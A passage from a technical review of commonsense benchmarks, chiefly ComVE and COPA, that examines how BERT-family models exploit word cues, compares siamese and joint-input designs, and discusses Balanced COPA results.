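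Much simpler models give some idea of what the training set teaches without BERT-style pretraining. In *TeamJUST at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, Mohammed and Abdullah (2020) trained three recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. These scored 62.0%, 66.3% and 68.6%, while the paper's BERT-base model scored 87.9%. The paper mentions no pretrained word vectors, so the networks presumably learned only from the competition's data. They could have learned surface cues, facts that recur across items, or both. Either way, most of BERT's margin over chance seems to depend on pretraining.

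Pretraining can strengthen a surface cue as well as supply knowledge. A recurrent network trained on ten nonsensical statements containing "elephant" can learn to associate that word with nonsense. A pretrained encoder already represents "elephant" and "whale" as similar, so it can extend the association to "whale" even if that word never appears in the fine-tuning data.

Fadel and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on fixed sentence vectors from another pretrained encoder and got 80% on the test set. They also trained one on weighted word counts, which ignore word order and carry no outside knowledge. Its score would be the most useful in the comparison for judging single-word cues, but they report only that it was below 80%.

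The teams got conflicting results on whether capital letters help BERT, which comes in a cased version that distinguishes capitals from small letters and an uncased version that does not. Fadel and colleagues found the cased version about six points better on the test set, at both model sizes, and concluded that the task is case-sensitive. Capitals should have no bearing on whether a statement makes sense, so a six-point advantage would suggest that workers capitalised sensible and nonsensical statements differently. But Liu found the uncased version better. Mohammed and Abdullah tested the effect more directly by converting the text to lower case and removing the punctuation, and their BERT-large dropped only from 91.7% to 91.4%, a difference of three items. Capitals and punctuation are probably not an important cue in subtask A.

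Liu's models all gave the same answer on about two thirds of the test items. Almost all of these were pairs that differ in one place, such as "The sky is blue" and "The sky is underground", where people commonly write the sensible statement but not the other. The models disagreed more often when the statements used the same words in a different order, such as feeding a mouse to a snake and feeding a snake to a mouse, or when the two had little in common. This is consistent with the models relying on familiarity for many of the easy items. However, Liu doesn't report accuracy for each type, and models that understood the sentences would also agree on easy items.

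### ELECTRA's pretraining task

If ELECTRA's lead in CS-NET's comparison is real, a natural explanation is that detecting replaced words in pretraining prepared it for subtask A.

The two tasks are less alike than they sound. *ELECTRA is a Zero-Shot Learner, Too* (2022) explains that a token counts as original if it matches the source text, even when the generator produced it. The label records whether the word changed, not whether the sentence makes sense. If the generator turns "John put a turkey into the fridge" into "John put a chicken into the fridge", ELECTRA should mark "chicken" as replaced, even though the new sentence is sensible. This rewards ELECTRA for judging which word a writer would have used, and knowledge of the world is only one way to do that.

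Nobody appears to have tested the explanation on ComVE. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) ran the nearest test, in *Prompting ELECTRA*, on nine other tasks, such as telling whether a film review is positive. They inserted each possible answer into a sentence and used ELECTRA's original output layer to judge which answer looked less like a replacement. With 16 training examples per label, ELECTRA-base beat BERT-base by 10.2 points on average and RoBERTa-base by 3.1. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, its leads were 3.1 and 1.1 points. ELECTRA therefore gained more than the other two models when the task resembled its pretraining, as the explanation predicts.

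Xia and colleagues also suggest a mechanism. When they masked the word "terrible" in a text, RoBERTa often gave "terrible" and "great" similar probabilities. ELECTRA's generator is also a masked-word model, so it probably produced many such opposites as replacements, which the main model had to learn to detect. That skill would help with ComVE pairs that swap "hot" for "cold" or "bigger" for "smaller". However, they inferred the generator's behavior from RoBERTa's predictions and did not examine the generator's output.

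Their results make it doubtful that the mechanism explains CS-NET's gap. On the four datasets where they varied the number of examples, ELECTRA and RoBERTa converged at about 256 examples per label, and ComVE has 10,000 training items. With full training sets, ELECTRA led RoBERTa by an average of 1.2 points, versus 2.9 in CS-NET's comparison.

ELECTRA was pretrained to spot replaced words, and choosing a statement (subtask A) is more like that task than choosing a reason (subtask B). If this pretraining explains ELECTRA's advantage, the advantage should be larger on subtask A. Dash and colleagues found this pattern, with an advantage of 2.9 points on subtask A and 0.2 on subtask B. Ngo and colleagues found the opposite, with ELECTRA 3.3 points behind RoBERTa on subtask A and 0.4 ahead on subtask B.

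A proper test would pretrain encoders of the same size on the same text, changing only the pretraining task, and fine-tune each of them on ComVE several times. If ELECTRA's task improved scores, that would count against the view that ComVE scores come only from cues in its labels, because the advantage would come from pretraining, which doesn't use those labels. It would not show that ELECTRA has more commonsense. A model trained to detect unusual wording could reject the elephant sentence because "elephant" rarely appears near "fridge". It might also learn the workers' writing habits more easily.

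### Why development and test scores agree

Dash and colleagues' RoBERTa-large scored 95.2% on the development set and 94.8% on the test set, a difference well within sampling error. This is reasonable evidence that they did not overfit their settings to the 997 development items, since overfitted settings would have done noticeably worse on new items.

Other teams' gaps are also small. The nine encoders that Fadel and colleagues tested lost 0.4 points on average between the two sets. Jon and colleagues' English encoders each lost between 1.0 and 2.4 points. The team built its final entry by trying every combination of 12 saved models on the development set, and the entry's score fell from 97.3% to 95.8%. Some of these scores were therefore slightly inflated, but they give no sign that the models failed on new items from the same source.

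A shortcut would pass this check without difficulty. Suppose that words for exotic animals and other unlikely objects occur in only one statement of a pair in 40% of items, and that this is the nonsensical statement 90% of the time. A model that rejects the statement with the exotic word, and guesses otherwise, will score

$$0.40 \times 0.90 + \frac{1 - 0.40}{2} = 0.66$$

or 66%, on the development set. The test set comes from the same pool of workers following the same rules, so the word occurs about as often and marks nonsense about as reliably there. The model scores about 66% again. The gap is zero, even though the model knows nothing about what fits in a fridge. On mirrored pairs, where the same words are wrong half the time, it would fall to 50%.

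Larger development and test sets would only measure the 66% more precisely. It would be more useful to put all of a worker's items in the same set, so that a model could no longer exploit one person's habit of writing about elephants. The model could still exploit habits that most people share when asked to invent nonsense, and these probably matter more for ComVE because it has hundreds of writers.

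### Scores since 2022

Combining its three encoders raised ALMEn's score on subtask A to 97.9% in 2022, above the competition's winning 97.0%. This seems to be the highest published score for a system built only from BERT-family models. Larger language models have since matched it without fine-tuning. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2, a family of general text-generating models. Each model was given 20 solved examples with explanations, then asked to answer each test item. The 7-billion-parameter model scored between 52% and 55%, barely above guessing, and the 13-billion model reached about 76%. The 70-billion model scored 97.7% when it answered before explaining and 98.5% when it explained first.

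The 98.5% appears to be the highest published score on subtask A, about one item above the 98.4% reported for Flan-T5. Twenty examples are too few to teach a model which of several hundred words tend to signal nonsense, so a large enough model can evidently solve almost all of ComVE without learning its cues from the training set. The model's pretraining text may have included the items themselves, and the failure of the 7-billion version does not rule this out, because larger models memorise more of their training text.

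In 2025 Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models on ComVE and two other datasets, and found that larger models within each family were more accurate. Some of the smallest models did worse than guessing because they could not produce an answer in the required format.

With scores this high, researchers now use ComVE mainly to study explanations. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, uses it to test whether models can explain what is wrong with "sugar is used to make coffee sour". No one seems to have published a subtask A score for a model released in 2026.

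Unlike a fine-tuned BERT, these newer models can explain why they reject a statement, but the explanation is poor evidence of how they decided. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* looked at ComVE items where inserting a single word had changed a model's answer. In 70% to 73% of those cases, the model's first explanation did not mention the inserted word. A model could likewise reject the elephant statement because of a surface cue and then explain, correctly, that elephants are bigger than fridges.

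## Scoring each sentence separately or reading both together

Some ComVE teams fed each statement to their encoders separately, and others fed both in one input, which is one reason their scores are hard to compare. This choice determines how a model's outputs can contradict each other, and it may also affect which surface cues the model learns.

### Three designs

A single-statement classifier reads one statement at a time. Its input is the CLS token, the statement and a separator token called SEP. The output layer multiplies the final CLS vector $x$ by a list of weights $W$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the resulting score into a probability that the statement makes sense:

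$$\sigma(Wx) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-Wx}}$$

In training, the turkey statement is labeled "sensible" and the elephant statement "nonsense", and the model treats them as unrelated examples. It classifies a statement as sensible if the predicted probability of that label is above 0.5.

A single-sequence model reads both statements in one input. Jon and colleagues, for example, gave BERT the input "[CLS] statement 1 [SEP] statement 2 [SEP]" and trained it to classify which statement was nonsensical. The vector for "elephant" in one statement can then include information from "turkey" in the other, so the model can find and compare the words that differ.

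A siamese model runs one encoder on each statement separately, which gives two vectors, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It multiplies both by the same weights and turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to one. Dash and colleagues used this design for CS-NET:

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{Wx_1}}{e^{Wx_1} + e^{Wx_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-W(x_1 - x_2)}} = \sigma\big(W(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

The middle step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{Wx_1}$, which gives the same logistic function as before, but applied to the difference between the two scores.

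Suppose the turkey statement scores 2.0 and the elephant statement 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the siamese model gives the turkey statement a probability of 0.82 and the elephant statement 0.18. A single-statement classifier with the same scores gives them 0.88 and 0.62 and accepts both. If both scores were 2.5 lower, at −0.5 and −2.0, the classifier would give them 0.38 and 0.12 and label both as nonsense, while the siamese model would still give 0.82 and 0.18.

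Training a siamese model never fixes where zero should be, so its score does not measure whether a statement makes sense. In practice, the scores can still be informative about single sentences. *LLM Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2024) trained models to choose among several answers, then applied one constant threshold to their scores. When a language model wrote the training data, this method was better at labelling single answers as right or wrong than training directly on right-or-wrong labels.

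### Contradictions and sentence order

The siamese model cannot reject both statements or accept both. It makes the same choice whichever statement comes first, because swapping them only changes the sign of the difference between their scores. Its rankings are also transitive, because each statement's score doesn't depend on the other statement. If the model scores a turkey in the fridge higher than a chair, and a chair higher than an elephant, it must score the turkey higher than the elephant. Statisticians call this way of comparing scores the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. ComVE doesn't test for transitivity, because its statements come in isolated pairs.

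A single-sequence model's two probabilities also add up to one, but only within a given order of the statements. Reversing the order changes the encoder's input, and the model may pick whichever statement comes first both times. BERT makes similar order-related errors on other tasks. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) tested BERT models that read two sentences in one input and judge whether they mean the same thing. Reversing the sentences changed some of the judgments, although the right answer doesn't depend on order. *Striking a Balance* (2022) attributes the problem partly to positional embeddings, the vectors that represent each token's position, and adds a training penalty when the two orders give different outputs.

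Reversing the order of the sentences can have little effect on accuracy. In *Symmetric Regularization based BERT for Pair-wise Semantic Reasoning* (2019), fine-tuning BERT-base on reversed pairs lowered accuracy by about half a point on each of two sentence-inference datasets. However, accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong. Researchers could check for this on ComVE by swapping the statements in every test pair and counting the changed answers, but no team appears to have reported doing so.

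Liu, Guo and colleagues avoided the problem in their system, LMVE. Their ALBERT model processes each pair twice, once in each order. It scores both sequences with the same weights and converts the two scores into probabilities. Swapping the statements only swaps the two sequences, so the choice cannot change. This keeps the consistency of a siamese model while giving the encoder both statements at once. Transitivity is no longer guaranteed, because a statement's score depends on the statement it is paired with.

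### Where the comparison happens in a siamese model

The encoder in Dash and colleagues' subtask B model scores each candidate separately, so sharing weights does not pass information between the candidates, although Dash and colleagues write that it "enables efficient information exchange." The turkey statement would get the same score whether or not the encoder also scored the elephant statement. A single-statement classifier also uses the same weights for every statement. The model compares the candidates only when it converts their scores into probabilities, and in the training loss computed from those probabilities.

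They also write that their subtask A model could focus on the features that differ between the statements. This is closer to the truth, but the reason is the loss. If statement 1 is the sensible one, each training step changes the output weights in proportion to

$$\big(1 - P(1)\big)(x_1 - x_2)$$

which is $0.18\,(x_1 - x_2)$ in the example. Anything the two vectors have in common, such as a contribution from "John", cancels out. For a single-statement classifier with the same scores, the change is in proportion to $0.12\,x_1 - 0.62\,x_2$. A feature present equally in both vectors then has its weight pushed down by 0.50 times its size, even though it cannot help to tell the statements apart. Over thousands of pairs such pushes should roughly average out, but they add noise to training.

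### CS-NET's three steps

Dash and colleagues arrived at the siamese design after trying two others with BERT-base. Their scores on the development set were:

| Encoder weights | Input | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | one statement | sensible or not | 77.1% |
| trained | both statements, joined by "makes more sense than" | claim correct or not | 84.3% |
| trained | each statement separately | probabilities over the pair (siamese) | 88.6% |

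The score rose from 77.1% to 84.3% when the input changed and training could also alter the encoder. It rose to 88.6% when the statements were separated again, the joining phrase was removed, and the yes/no labels were replaced with a choice between the two statements. We cannot tell how much each change contributed to either gain. The joining phrase had some effect by itself, since using "because" gave lower scores.

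Dash and colleagues say the siamese design removes what they call a logical fallacy: when earlier models made mistakes, they tended to classify both statements as nonsense. A much simpler remedy keeps the single-statement classifier and rejects whichever statement has the lower probability. Fadel and colleagues did this with a trained BERT-base and scored 87.3% on the test set, close to CS-NET's 88.6% on the development set.

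Contradictory labels can hide a lot of ability. If a classifier accepts or rejects both statements, exactly one of its two labels is right. Suppose a coin toss settles those pairs. Then

$$\text{pair choices right} = P(\text{both labels right}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{one label right})$$

which is just the average accuracy of the single labels. Choosing the statement with the higher probability can do much better than the coin. Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *Two is Better than Many?*, report the necessary figures for PIQA, a test where a model picks the better of two ways to do an everyday physical task. They trained DeBERTa to label each solution separately. It rejected both solutions in 19.4% of items, accepted both in 25.6% and labelled both correctly in 51.1%. A coin toss would bring the last figure to about 73.6%, but choosing the solution with the higher probability gave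 86.1%. A gain of 12 points thus came from the decision rule alone, with no change to the model.

This is about as large as the gain from CS-NET's simplest version to its siamese one. The two cases may not be comparable, because Dash and colleagues do not say whether 77.1% is the share of statements or of pairs that the model got right. Training BERT-base on single statements with the same settings as the siamese model, then comparing the two probabilities, would settle the matter.

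### Siamese scorers and SBERT

"Siamese" also describes sentence-embedding models such as SBERT (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). These also run one encoder on two sentences separately, but they are trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Similarity can't show which statement in a ComVE pair makes sense, because it measures how alike the turkey and elephant statements are and is the same whichever statement comes first. CS-NET's model instead gives each vector a score and compares the scores.

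Markchom, Dhruva and colleagues (2020), in *UoR at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, used SBERT-type embeddings for ComVE. The embedding models had already been trained on sentence-inference data, and some versions also on similarity ratings. The team turned each statement into a vector, trained a separate classifier to label single statements, and rejected the statement with the lower value. The system scored 67.6% in the competition, but this shouldn't count against CS-NET's design, because the system used vectors from siamese training as input to a single-statement classifier.

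The low score probably has more to do with the classifier than with the embeddings. In the paper's experiments, a recurrent network on top of the embeddings scored at most 67.3% on the test set, while an ordinary network with four hidden layers reached 84.9%. That second network scored 50.8% without the embeddings.

Dash and colleagues concluded from CS-NET that good performance required training the encoder. But Markchom and colleagues reached 84.9% without training theirs on ComVE, slightly above the 84.3% of CS-NET's middle version, though the two were scored on different sets. As BERT's developers warned, its CLS vector is a poor summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, so CS-NET's 77.1% may reflect that weakness more than any drawback of reading statements one at a time.

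### Same encoder, different inputs

Three teams' development scores allow a rough comparison of the designs with the encoder held fixed:

| Encoder | Both statements, one order (Jon and colleagues) | Both statements, both orders (Liu, Guo and colleagues) | Siamese (Dash and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.6% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 86.9% | – | 90.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.6% | 93.6% | 95.2% |

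The siamese models beat the one-order models by 5.1, 3.8 and 1.6 points. Reading both orders closed the gap for BERT-base but did not help RoBERTa-large. The teams also used different training settings and data, which can change scores by several points, as earlier comparisons of BERT-base across teams showed.

More teams tried RoBERTa-large. Wan and Huang (2020), in *KaLM at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, used the same formula as CS-NET and scored 95.7% on the development set. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *IIE-NLP-NUT at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, got 94.6% from a plain siamese version. *CS-NLP team at SemEval-2020 Task 4* reports 96.1% for separate inputs and 95% for joined ones. Overall, siamese versions of RoBERTa-large scored between 94.6% and 96.1%, and joined versions between 93.6% and 95%. The siamese design seems to have a small advantage, but the CS-NLP team and Wan and Huang also trained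 on the 2,021 trial pairs.

Two teams each compared the designs within one system and got opposite results. The CS-NLP team's RoBERTa scored 1.1 points higher with separate inputs, while Liu, Guo and colleagues' ALBERT-xxlarge scored 0.8 points lower. These gaps amount to about 11 and 8 of the 997 items, and neither team reports repeat runs, so both could easily be noise.

Changing the wording of the input had a larger effect in one case. Xing and colleagues put the question "If the following statement is in common sense?" before each statement. Test accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.8%, even though the question is the same for both statements and so contains no information about which is nonsense. They suggest that the question helps the model retrieve what it learned in pretraining. However, accuracy on the development set rose by only 0.9 points, so some of the test gain may be luck.

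The final competition scores don't show which design is better. Jon and colleagues' system, BUT-FIT, read the statements together and scored 95.8% on the test set, one point above CS-NET. But BUT-FIT combined five ALBERT-xxlarge models, and a single one scored 95.4%. CS-NET used RoBERTa-large, and Jon and colleagues reached only 91.7% with that encoder. ALBERT-xxlarge is usually the stronger encoder on ComVE, which could account for the whole difference between BUT-FIT and CS-NET.

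### Controlled experiments on other benchmarks

The best evidence on the effect of design comes from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*. They used the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. For example, in "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", "he" is probably Jim. The best score on a public leaderboard had jumped from 64% to 89% when RoBERTa appeared, but the RoBERTa entry also used a different design. It chose between the candidate names, whereas the earlier BERT system judged one name at a time.

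Liu, Huang and colleagues tested several designs with the same encoders. In most designs, the model reads the sentence with one name in place of the pronoun, such as "Jim yelled at Kevin because Jim was so upset". They ran each design 60 times with different settings and random seeds. The table gives the 75th percentile of validation accuracy, the score that a quarter of the runs exceeded. Always giving the more common answer would score 63.5%.

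| Design | RoBERTa-large | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one name at a time, accept it if its probability is above 0.5 | 63.5% | 67.3% |
| Same training, but choose the highest-scoring name | 67.3% | 72.1% |
| Train on yes/no labels for all names in a sentence together | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| Train on probabilities that add up to one across names (siamese) | 82.0% | 68.3% |
| Fill the pronoun's place with the pretrained masked-word layer | 86.5% | 76.9% |

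Comparing the candidates at the end added about 4 points for RoBERTa and 5 for BERT. The siamese loss then helped RoBERTa a lot but made BERT slightly worse. The highest-scoring design masks the pronoun and uses the pretrained output layer to score how well each name fits, so it doesn't have to learn a new output layer from a few hundred examples.

The WSC validation set has 104 items, so each item changes accuracy by about one percentage point. For the 146 test items, the researchers combined the five best RoBERTa runs of each design. The siamese version scored 77%, while the version that trained on one name at a time and compared at the end and the masked-word version both scored 86%. The siamese loss is not reliably better, even for RoBERTa. On WinoGrande, a larger collection of similar items filtered to remove easy ones, the siamese RoBERTa scored 53.1%, barely above chance, and the masked-word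 version scored 67.5%.

In these results, which encoder did better also depended on the design. RoBERTa beat BERT by 13.7 points on the validation set with the siamese design, but was 4.8 points behind when the model was trained on one name at a time and compared the names at the end. The two were within a point of each other in the design of the original BERT entry, which classifies the vectors of the name and the pronoun. The same might be true on ComVE. RoBERTa beat a BERT of the same size in all five entries compared earlier, which fine-tuned their encoders. But when Markchom and colleagues put their four-layer network on top of fixed embeddings, BERT-base scored slightly higher than RoBERTa-base on the test set (84.9% to 84.1%).

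Ghosal and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss more cleanly, on eleven datasets with five runs each. They kept the encoder and inputs the same and always chose the candidate with the highest probability. They varied only whether training used a separate yes/no label for each candidate or, as in a siamese model, probabilities that add up to one across the candidates. The yes/no labels usually did better. With RoBERTa-large, they raised accuracy from 85.3% to 87.5% on a test of which event best explains two observations. But the siamese loss scored 1.7 to 2.8 points higher on PIQA and one other dataset, the two whose candidates share most of their words.

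ComVE pairs also tend to share most of their words, so the siamese loss would probably help there by a similar amount. It should help with near-identical candidates because their shared features cancel out. However, neither study gave the encoder both candidate sentences in one input, so they don't show whether reading the statements together is better or worse.

### Which shortcuts each design allows

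A siamese model can use any cue present in a single statement. In the example, a model that has learned nothing about sizes could produce the 0.82 by subtracting 1.5 from the score of any statement containing "elephant". Cancelling shared features does not remove this cue, because "elephant" appears in only one statement. It even steers training towards the words that differ, which carry both the surface cues and the information needed to answer properly.

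A model could also combine knowledge of sizes with the elephant penalty. Suppose the knowledge adds 1.0 to the correct statement's score and the penalty subtracts 1.5 from the elephant statement's score. In the original pair, the turkey statement leads by 2.5, and the model gives it a probability of 0.92. In the mirrored pair, the correct statement is that an elephant is bigger than a fridge. Its score is now 0.5 lower than the other statement's, and the model gives it a probability of 0.38.

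A single-statement classifier whose probabilities are compared at the end can learn exactly the same rules as a siamese encoder, because both assign one number to each statement. They differ only in training. A single-sequence model can learn these rules and also rules about how the two statements relate. If workers often wrote the sensible statement first and then altered a copy of it, a single-sequence model could use signs of which one is the altered copy. A siamese encoder scores each statement without the other, so it could use only the signs that appear in one statement alone.

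A single-sequence model could also use position as a cue, but not in ComVE, where the organisers randomised it.

Experiments on other benchmarks confirm that separate scoring does not prevent shortcuts. Siamese models used word cues on COPA, a test about causes and effects. In *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?*, Shah, Gupta and Roth (2020) tested a RoBERTa-large model that scores each answer separately and is trained with the siamese loss. Its accuracy on a collection of school science exams was 78.3% with the full input and still 55.3% when they removed the question.

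On QASC, a set of science questions with eight options each, the researchers replaced one wrong option with a copy of the question, and replaced that option's supporting text with ten more copies. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 7.9%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The model evidently gave high scores to options that repeated the question's words, even when the correct option was still available with its supporting text.

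Shah and colleagues argue that the siamese loss contributes to this, because a model can satisfy it using whatever feature most easily separates the right option from the wrong ones. They switched to yes/no labels and added damaged training examples, such as options with the question missing, all labeled "wrong". Accuracy on QASC without the question then fell from 34.3% to 12.3%, about chance, while accuracy on the full input dropped by only 2.6 points. They made both changes at once in this comparison, so the improvement may come more from the new examples than from the change in loss.

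The damaged examples work because they make the cues in the rest of the input unreliable. Adding mirrored pairs to the training set for ComVE's subtask A should have a similar effect, because penalising "elephant" would then not help a model of any design.

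## COPA: word cues, topic similarity and what removing them changed

COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, is older and smaller than ComVE, but researchers have checked it for cues much more thoroughly. Each item has a premise and two candidate answers, called alternatives, and the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of the premise. For example, the alternatives for the cause of "The man broke his toe" are "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot". The right answer depends on the premise, so the partial-input test works for COPA, although it does not work for ComVE's subtask A.

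### The items and the first systems

Melissa Roemmele and colleagues published COPA's 1,000 items in 2011, and a competition used them the next year. Two people answered every item, and the creators replaced the 26 on which the two disagreed (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012, *SemEval-2012 Task 7*). Half of the items form a development set and half a test set. The organisers supplied no training data because they wanted entrants to find causal knowledge in large text collections or databases. Researchers who fine-tune BERT-family models train on the 500 development items, a twentieth of the number ComVE provides for training.

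Roemmele and Gordon (2024) report in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* that the wrong alternatives were the hardest part to write. A wrong alternative should be related to the premise in topic or time but have no clear causal link to it. The sock alternative, for example, is also about feet. This requirement was meant to stop systems from succeeding just by counting which words occur together.

The early systems did count words. Most used pointwise mutual information:

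$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x, y)$ is how often two words occur near each other in a text collection, and $p(x)\,p(y)$ is how often they would by chance. If "hammer" has a higher PMI with "toe" than "sock" does, the method favours the answer with the hammer. It scored 58.8% with counts from old books and 65.4% with counts from ten million personal stories on blogs. A 2017 system by Sasaki and colleagues, which looked for causal expressions rather than just nearby words, scored 71.4%, compared with about 99% for people.

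### Word cues in the alternatives

Fine-tuned encoders did better. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) report averages over three runs of 76.5% for BERT-large and 87.7% for RoBERTa-large. Their models are siamese and score the premise with each alternative separately. The input always puts the cause first and omits the question, so the order of the two sentences is the model's only indication of whether it must choose a cause or an effect.

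Kavumba and colleagues looked for cues by applying Niven and Kao's measures to the training items. The table shows the five words with the highest coverage. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the accuracy of a rule that chooses between the alternatives using only that word, and guesses when it can't. For "the" and "to", the rule chooses the alternative without the word.

| Word | Coverage | Productivity | Accuracy from this word alone |
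|---|---|---|---|
| a | 21.2% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| the | 17.0% | 38.8% | 51.9% |
| to | 16.4% | 40.2% | 51.6% |
| was | 11.0% | 61.8% | 51.3% |
| in | 9.4% | 55.3% | 50.5% |

These cues are weak. "A" occurs only in the right alternative in 61 items and only in the wrong one in 45. The test used earlier to compare encoders gives $z = 16/\sqrt{106} \approx 1.6$, so this imbalance could easily be chance. Of the five words, only "the" passes the 1.96 threshold, at 2.1, and one such result in five is not surprising. An imbalance that arose by chance in the training set would not help a model on the test set.

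Kavumba and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the alternatives alone. It scored 59.6% on the test set, more than four standard errors above 50%, so the alternatives contain some signal that carries over from the training set to the test set. That signal must be spread over many words or combinations of words, and some of it may not be a surface cue. Some events are more common than others whatever the premise, so a person who saw only the alternatives might also do slightly better than guessing. Kavumba and colleagues did not test people this way.

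### The easy and hard items

They used the same experiment to split the test set into 190 easy items, which the model without the premise got right in all three runs, and 310 hard items, which it got wrong at least once.

On many of the hard items, superficial cues point to the wrong answer, so the paper's description of these items as free of such cues is not quite right. An accuracy of 59.6% means 298 correct answers per run. If 190 of those are the easy items, the model got only 108 of the 310 hard items right, or 35%, which is well below chance. A model that relies on the cues should therefore do worse on the hard items than one that ignores them.

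BERT-large scored 83.9% on the easy items and 71.9% on the hard ones. RoBERTa-large scored 91.6% and 85.3%. The gap between easy and hard items is statistically significant for both models. BERT-large beat Sasaki and colleagues' system by 8.6 points on the easy items but by only 2.9 on the hard ones.

### Balanced COPA

Kavumba and colleagues next removed the word cues from the training data. For each of the 500 training items, they added a mirrored item with the same question and alternatives but a new premise that makes the other alternative right. For example, when the premise is "The man hid his feet", the likely cause is the hole in his sock. This brings every word in the alternatives to a productivity of 50%. The resulting dataset, Balanced COPA, has 1,000 training items and the same test set as COPA.

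Five fluent English speakers wrote the new premises. On samples of 100 items, the majority vote of crowdworkers was correct for 97% of the mirrored items and 100% of the originals. A few mirrored premises are tricky. One changes "I received a package in the mail" to "I received someone's package in the mail", which makes taking it to the post office the more likely result.

| Model | Training data | All | Easy | Hard |
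|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | COPA, 500 items | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT-large | Balanced COPA, 500 items | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT-large | Balanced COPA, 1,000 items | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | COPA, 500 items | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced COPA, 500 items | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced COPA, 1,000 items | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

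After training on all of Balanced COPA, each model did equally well on easy and hard items. BERT's overall score fell by only two points and RoBERTa's rose slightly. So the word cues better explain which items the models got right than how many they got right. Without the cues, BERT still scored 24 points above chance.

Kavumba and colleagues conclude that "BERT learns the task to a certain degree when forced to". The improvement on the hard items, which is the evidence for this, is smaller than it first appears. With 500 training items in both cases, BERT gained 0.9 points on the hard items and RoBERTa gained 0.1, while their scores varied by two or three points between runs. The larger gains came with twice as many training items. (The comparison at equal size is slightly unfair to Balanced COPA, because its mirrored pairs repeat the same alternatives and so contain less variety.)

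### Does RoBERTa use the word cues?

The 2019 paper states in its abstract that RoBERTa "does not appear to rely on superficial cues", but in its results section that the performance gap between easy and hard items "still suggests some reliance" on them. The Balanced COPA project page repeats both statements.

It is unclear whether RoBERTa's 6.3-point gap comes from word cues. Sasaki and colleagues' system has the same gap, 75.3% on the easy items against 69.0% on the hard ones, and it never trained on COPA's labels. The easy items may therefore be easier for other reasons, such as containing more common words. However, RoBERTa's gap is smaller than BERT's partly because RoBERTa is more accurate. Both models have an error rate 1.75 times as high on the hard items as on the easy ones.

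A better test is whether the gap shrinks when only the training data changes. Two later papers allow this comparison. In 2021, Kavumba and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sizes of RoBERTa. Han and Wang (2021) trained four encoders up to 20 times each and averaged the scores from the runs that had learned the training set. They report only overall and hard scores, so their easy scores here are calculated from those.

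| Encoder | Experiment | Gap after COPA | Gap after Balanced COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Kavumba and colleagues, 2019 | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| BERT-large | Han and Wang | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | Kavumba and colleagues, 2021 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Kavumba and colleagues, 2019 | 6.3 | −0.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | Kavumba and colleagues, 2021 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | Han and Wang | 8.4 | 0.8 |
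| ALBERT-xxlarge | Han and Wang | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | Han and Wang | 7.9 | 3.4 |

The gap between easy and hard items shrinks every time, on the same test items. Doubling the training set may explain some of this, but scores on the easy items fell for every encoder here, and it is hard to see why more data would cause that. RoBERTa probably used the cues, though less than BERT did, and the abstract's claim is too strong.

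Kavumba and colleagues (2021) also found a way to improve performance on both easy and hard items. They trained RoBERTa on 450 original items in short bursts, and after each burst adjusted its weights according to how well it did on a sample from 100 balanced items. This favors learning that transfers to items without word cues. RoBERTa-large reached 92.6% on the easy items and 89.7% on the hard ones.

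### What the gradients show

Kavumba and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of individual words. If $y$ is the model's score for an alternative and $x_t$ is the input vector of token $t$, the gradient $\partial y / \partial x_t$ describes how the score responds to a small change in that vector. They defined the sensitivity to a token as its share of the total:

$$s_t = \frac{\lVert \partial y / \partial x_t \rVert}{\sum_{t'} \lVert \partial y / \partial x_{t'} \rVert}$$

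If sensitivity were spread equally across an input of 20 tokens, each token's share would be 5%. BERT's sensitivity to "woman", which had a productivity of 25%, fell from 8.0% after training on COPA to 4.8% after training on Balanced COPA. Its sensitivity to "mother" (75%) fell from 5.2% to 4.0%, and to "went" (73%) from 6.0% to 5.2%. BERT showed no clear pattern for most less productive words, and RoBERTa showed no clear trend at all.

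This is weak evidence that BERT used a few strong cues. These are the words with the largest drops, and most of the drops are small. A large gradient also doesn't mean that the model uses the word as a cue for the right answer, since a model that understood the sentence would be sensitive to "mother" too. RoBERTa may show no trend simply because its cues were combinations of words.

### Why COPA did not collapse to chance

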